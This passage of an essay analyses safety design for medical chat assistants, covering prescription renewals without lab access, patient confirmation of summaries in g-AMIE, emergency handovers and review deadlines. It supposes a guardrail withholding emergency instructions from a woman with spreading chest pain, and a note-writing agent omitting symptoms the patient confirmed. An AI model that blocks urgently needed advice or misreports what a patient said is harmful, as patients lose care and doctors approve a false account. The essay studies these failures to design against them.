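A renewal could harm a patient even if she answers every question in Doctronic's interview correctly. The interview covers whether she has had the blood tests her drug requires. Suppose she takes sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug that is on Utah's list and can raise potassium. She had a blood test three weeks ago, so she truthfully answers yes. Her potassium was 5.8 mEq/L, which is too high, but nobody has told her and she feels fine.

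Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents to show that Doctronic's system can see lab results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record. Without that access, an assistant should ask the patient for the lab result and, if the patient doesn't know it, pass the request to a clinician who can look it up.

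A patient's confirmation also covers only the text she saw. g-AMIE's patients confirm a summary in the chat, but the doctor reads a note that another agent writes afterwards. If that note omits the abdominal pain, the doctor approves an account that differs from the one the patient confirmed. This is the same fault as approving 30 mEq on a card while the software sends 40. A developer could fix it by showing the patient the "subjective" part of the finished note, or by copying the confirmed facts into the note without rewriting them.

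A patient asked "Is this summary correct?" is likely to say yes quickly, and a missing allergy is hard to notice in a tidy paragraph. Separate questions about allergies, current medicines and the worst symptom take longer but give the patient something definite to answer. She also needs a way to answer "I'm not sure", and the note should record that answer for the doctor. In the Boston study, just over half of the patients felt extremely confident about filling in medical forms on their own, so an assistant can't assume that a patient who confirms "no anticoagulants" knows that her blood thinner is one.

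Facts can go out of date while the case waits for review. Before sending the doctor's message, the software could ask the patient whether anything has changed and return the case to the doctor if it has.

### When the patient can't wait for a review

Suppose a woman starts a chat about indigestion at ten in the evening and mentions halfway through that the pain has spread to her left arm. The clinic's doctors don't start reviewing conversations until eight the next morning. She could die if the assistant withholds advice until a doctor has approved it.

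Telling this woman to go to an emergency department would count as individualised advice under Vedadi and colleagues' definition, so a guardrail that applied the definition strictly would remove the instruction she needs. Emergency instructions therefore need an explicit exception. Clinicians can approve the wording in advance, and ordinary software can display it unchanged, without a model composing it or a guardrail softening it.

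Neither AMIE study shows how well a chatbot recognises such a moment with real patients. Brodeur and colleagues designed AMIE to recommend emergency care when necessary, but none of their 100 patients had to go to an emergency department. Two of the supervisors' three remarks concerned possible emergencies, which suggests that a watching doctor is hardest to replace in those cases.

A handover could work as follows (an illustration, not medical guidance). The assistant stops the interview and tells the woman to call the emergency number now. It asks where she is and sends a clinician on duty an alert with her name, phone number and the words that triggered it. If that clinician doesn't accept the case within a minute or two, the alert goes to the next one. The assistant must not tell her that someone is calling until a person has accepted the case, because she might wait for the call instead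 of dialling for help. If she stops typing, somebody phones her.

Such a rule will produce false alarms. If five of 1,000 conversations are real emergencies and the software flags all five along with 50 others, only one alert in eleven is real. Doctors would learn to click past a drug warning that was wrong that often. Here a false alarm leads to a phone call or an unnecessary trip, which is reasonable if a missed case could be a heart attack, but patients will also learn to ignore a service that sends too many of them to hospital.

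Less urgent cases need a deadline for review. A patient who hears nothing after a chat may assume the doctor found nothing wrong, even if nobody has opened the case. The assistant should tell her when to expect an answer, which symptoms mean she shouldn't wait for it, and whom to call if it doesn't come. If the deadline passes without a review, the case should go to another clinician, and the patient should get a message that no doctor has reviewed it yet.
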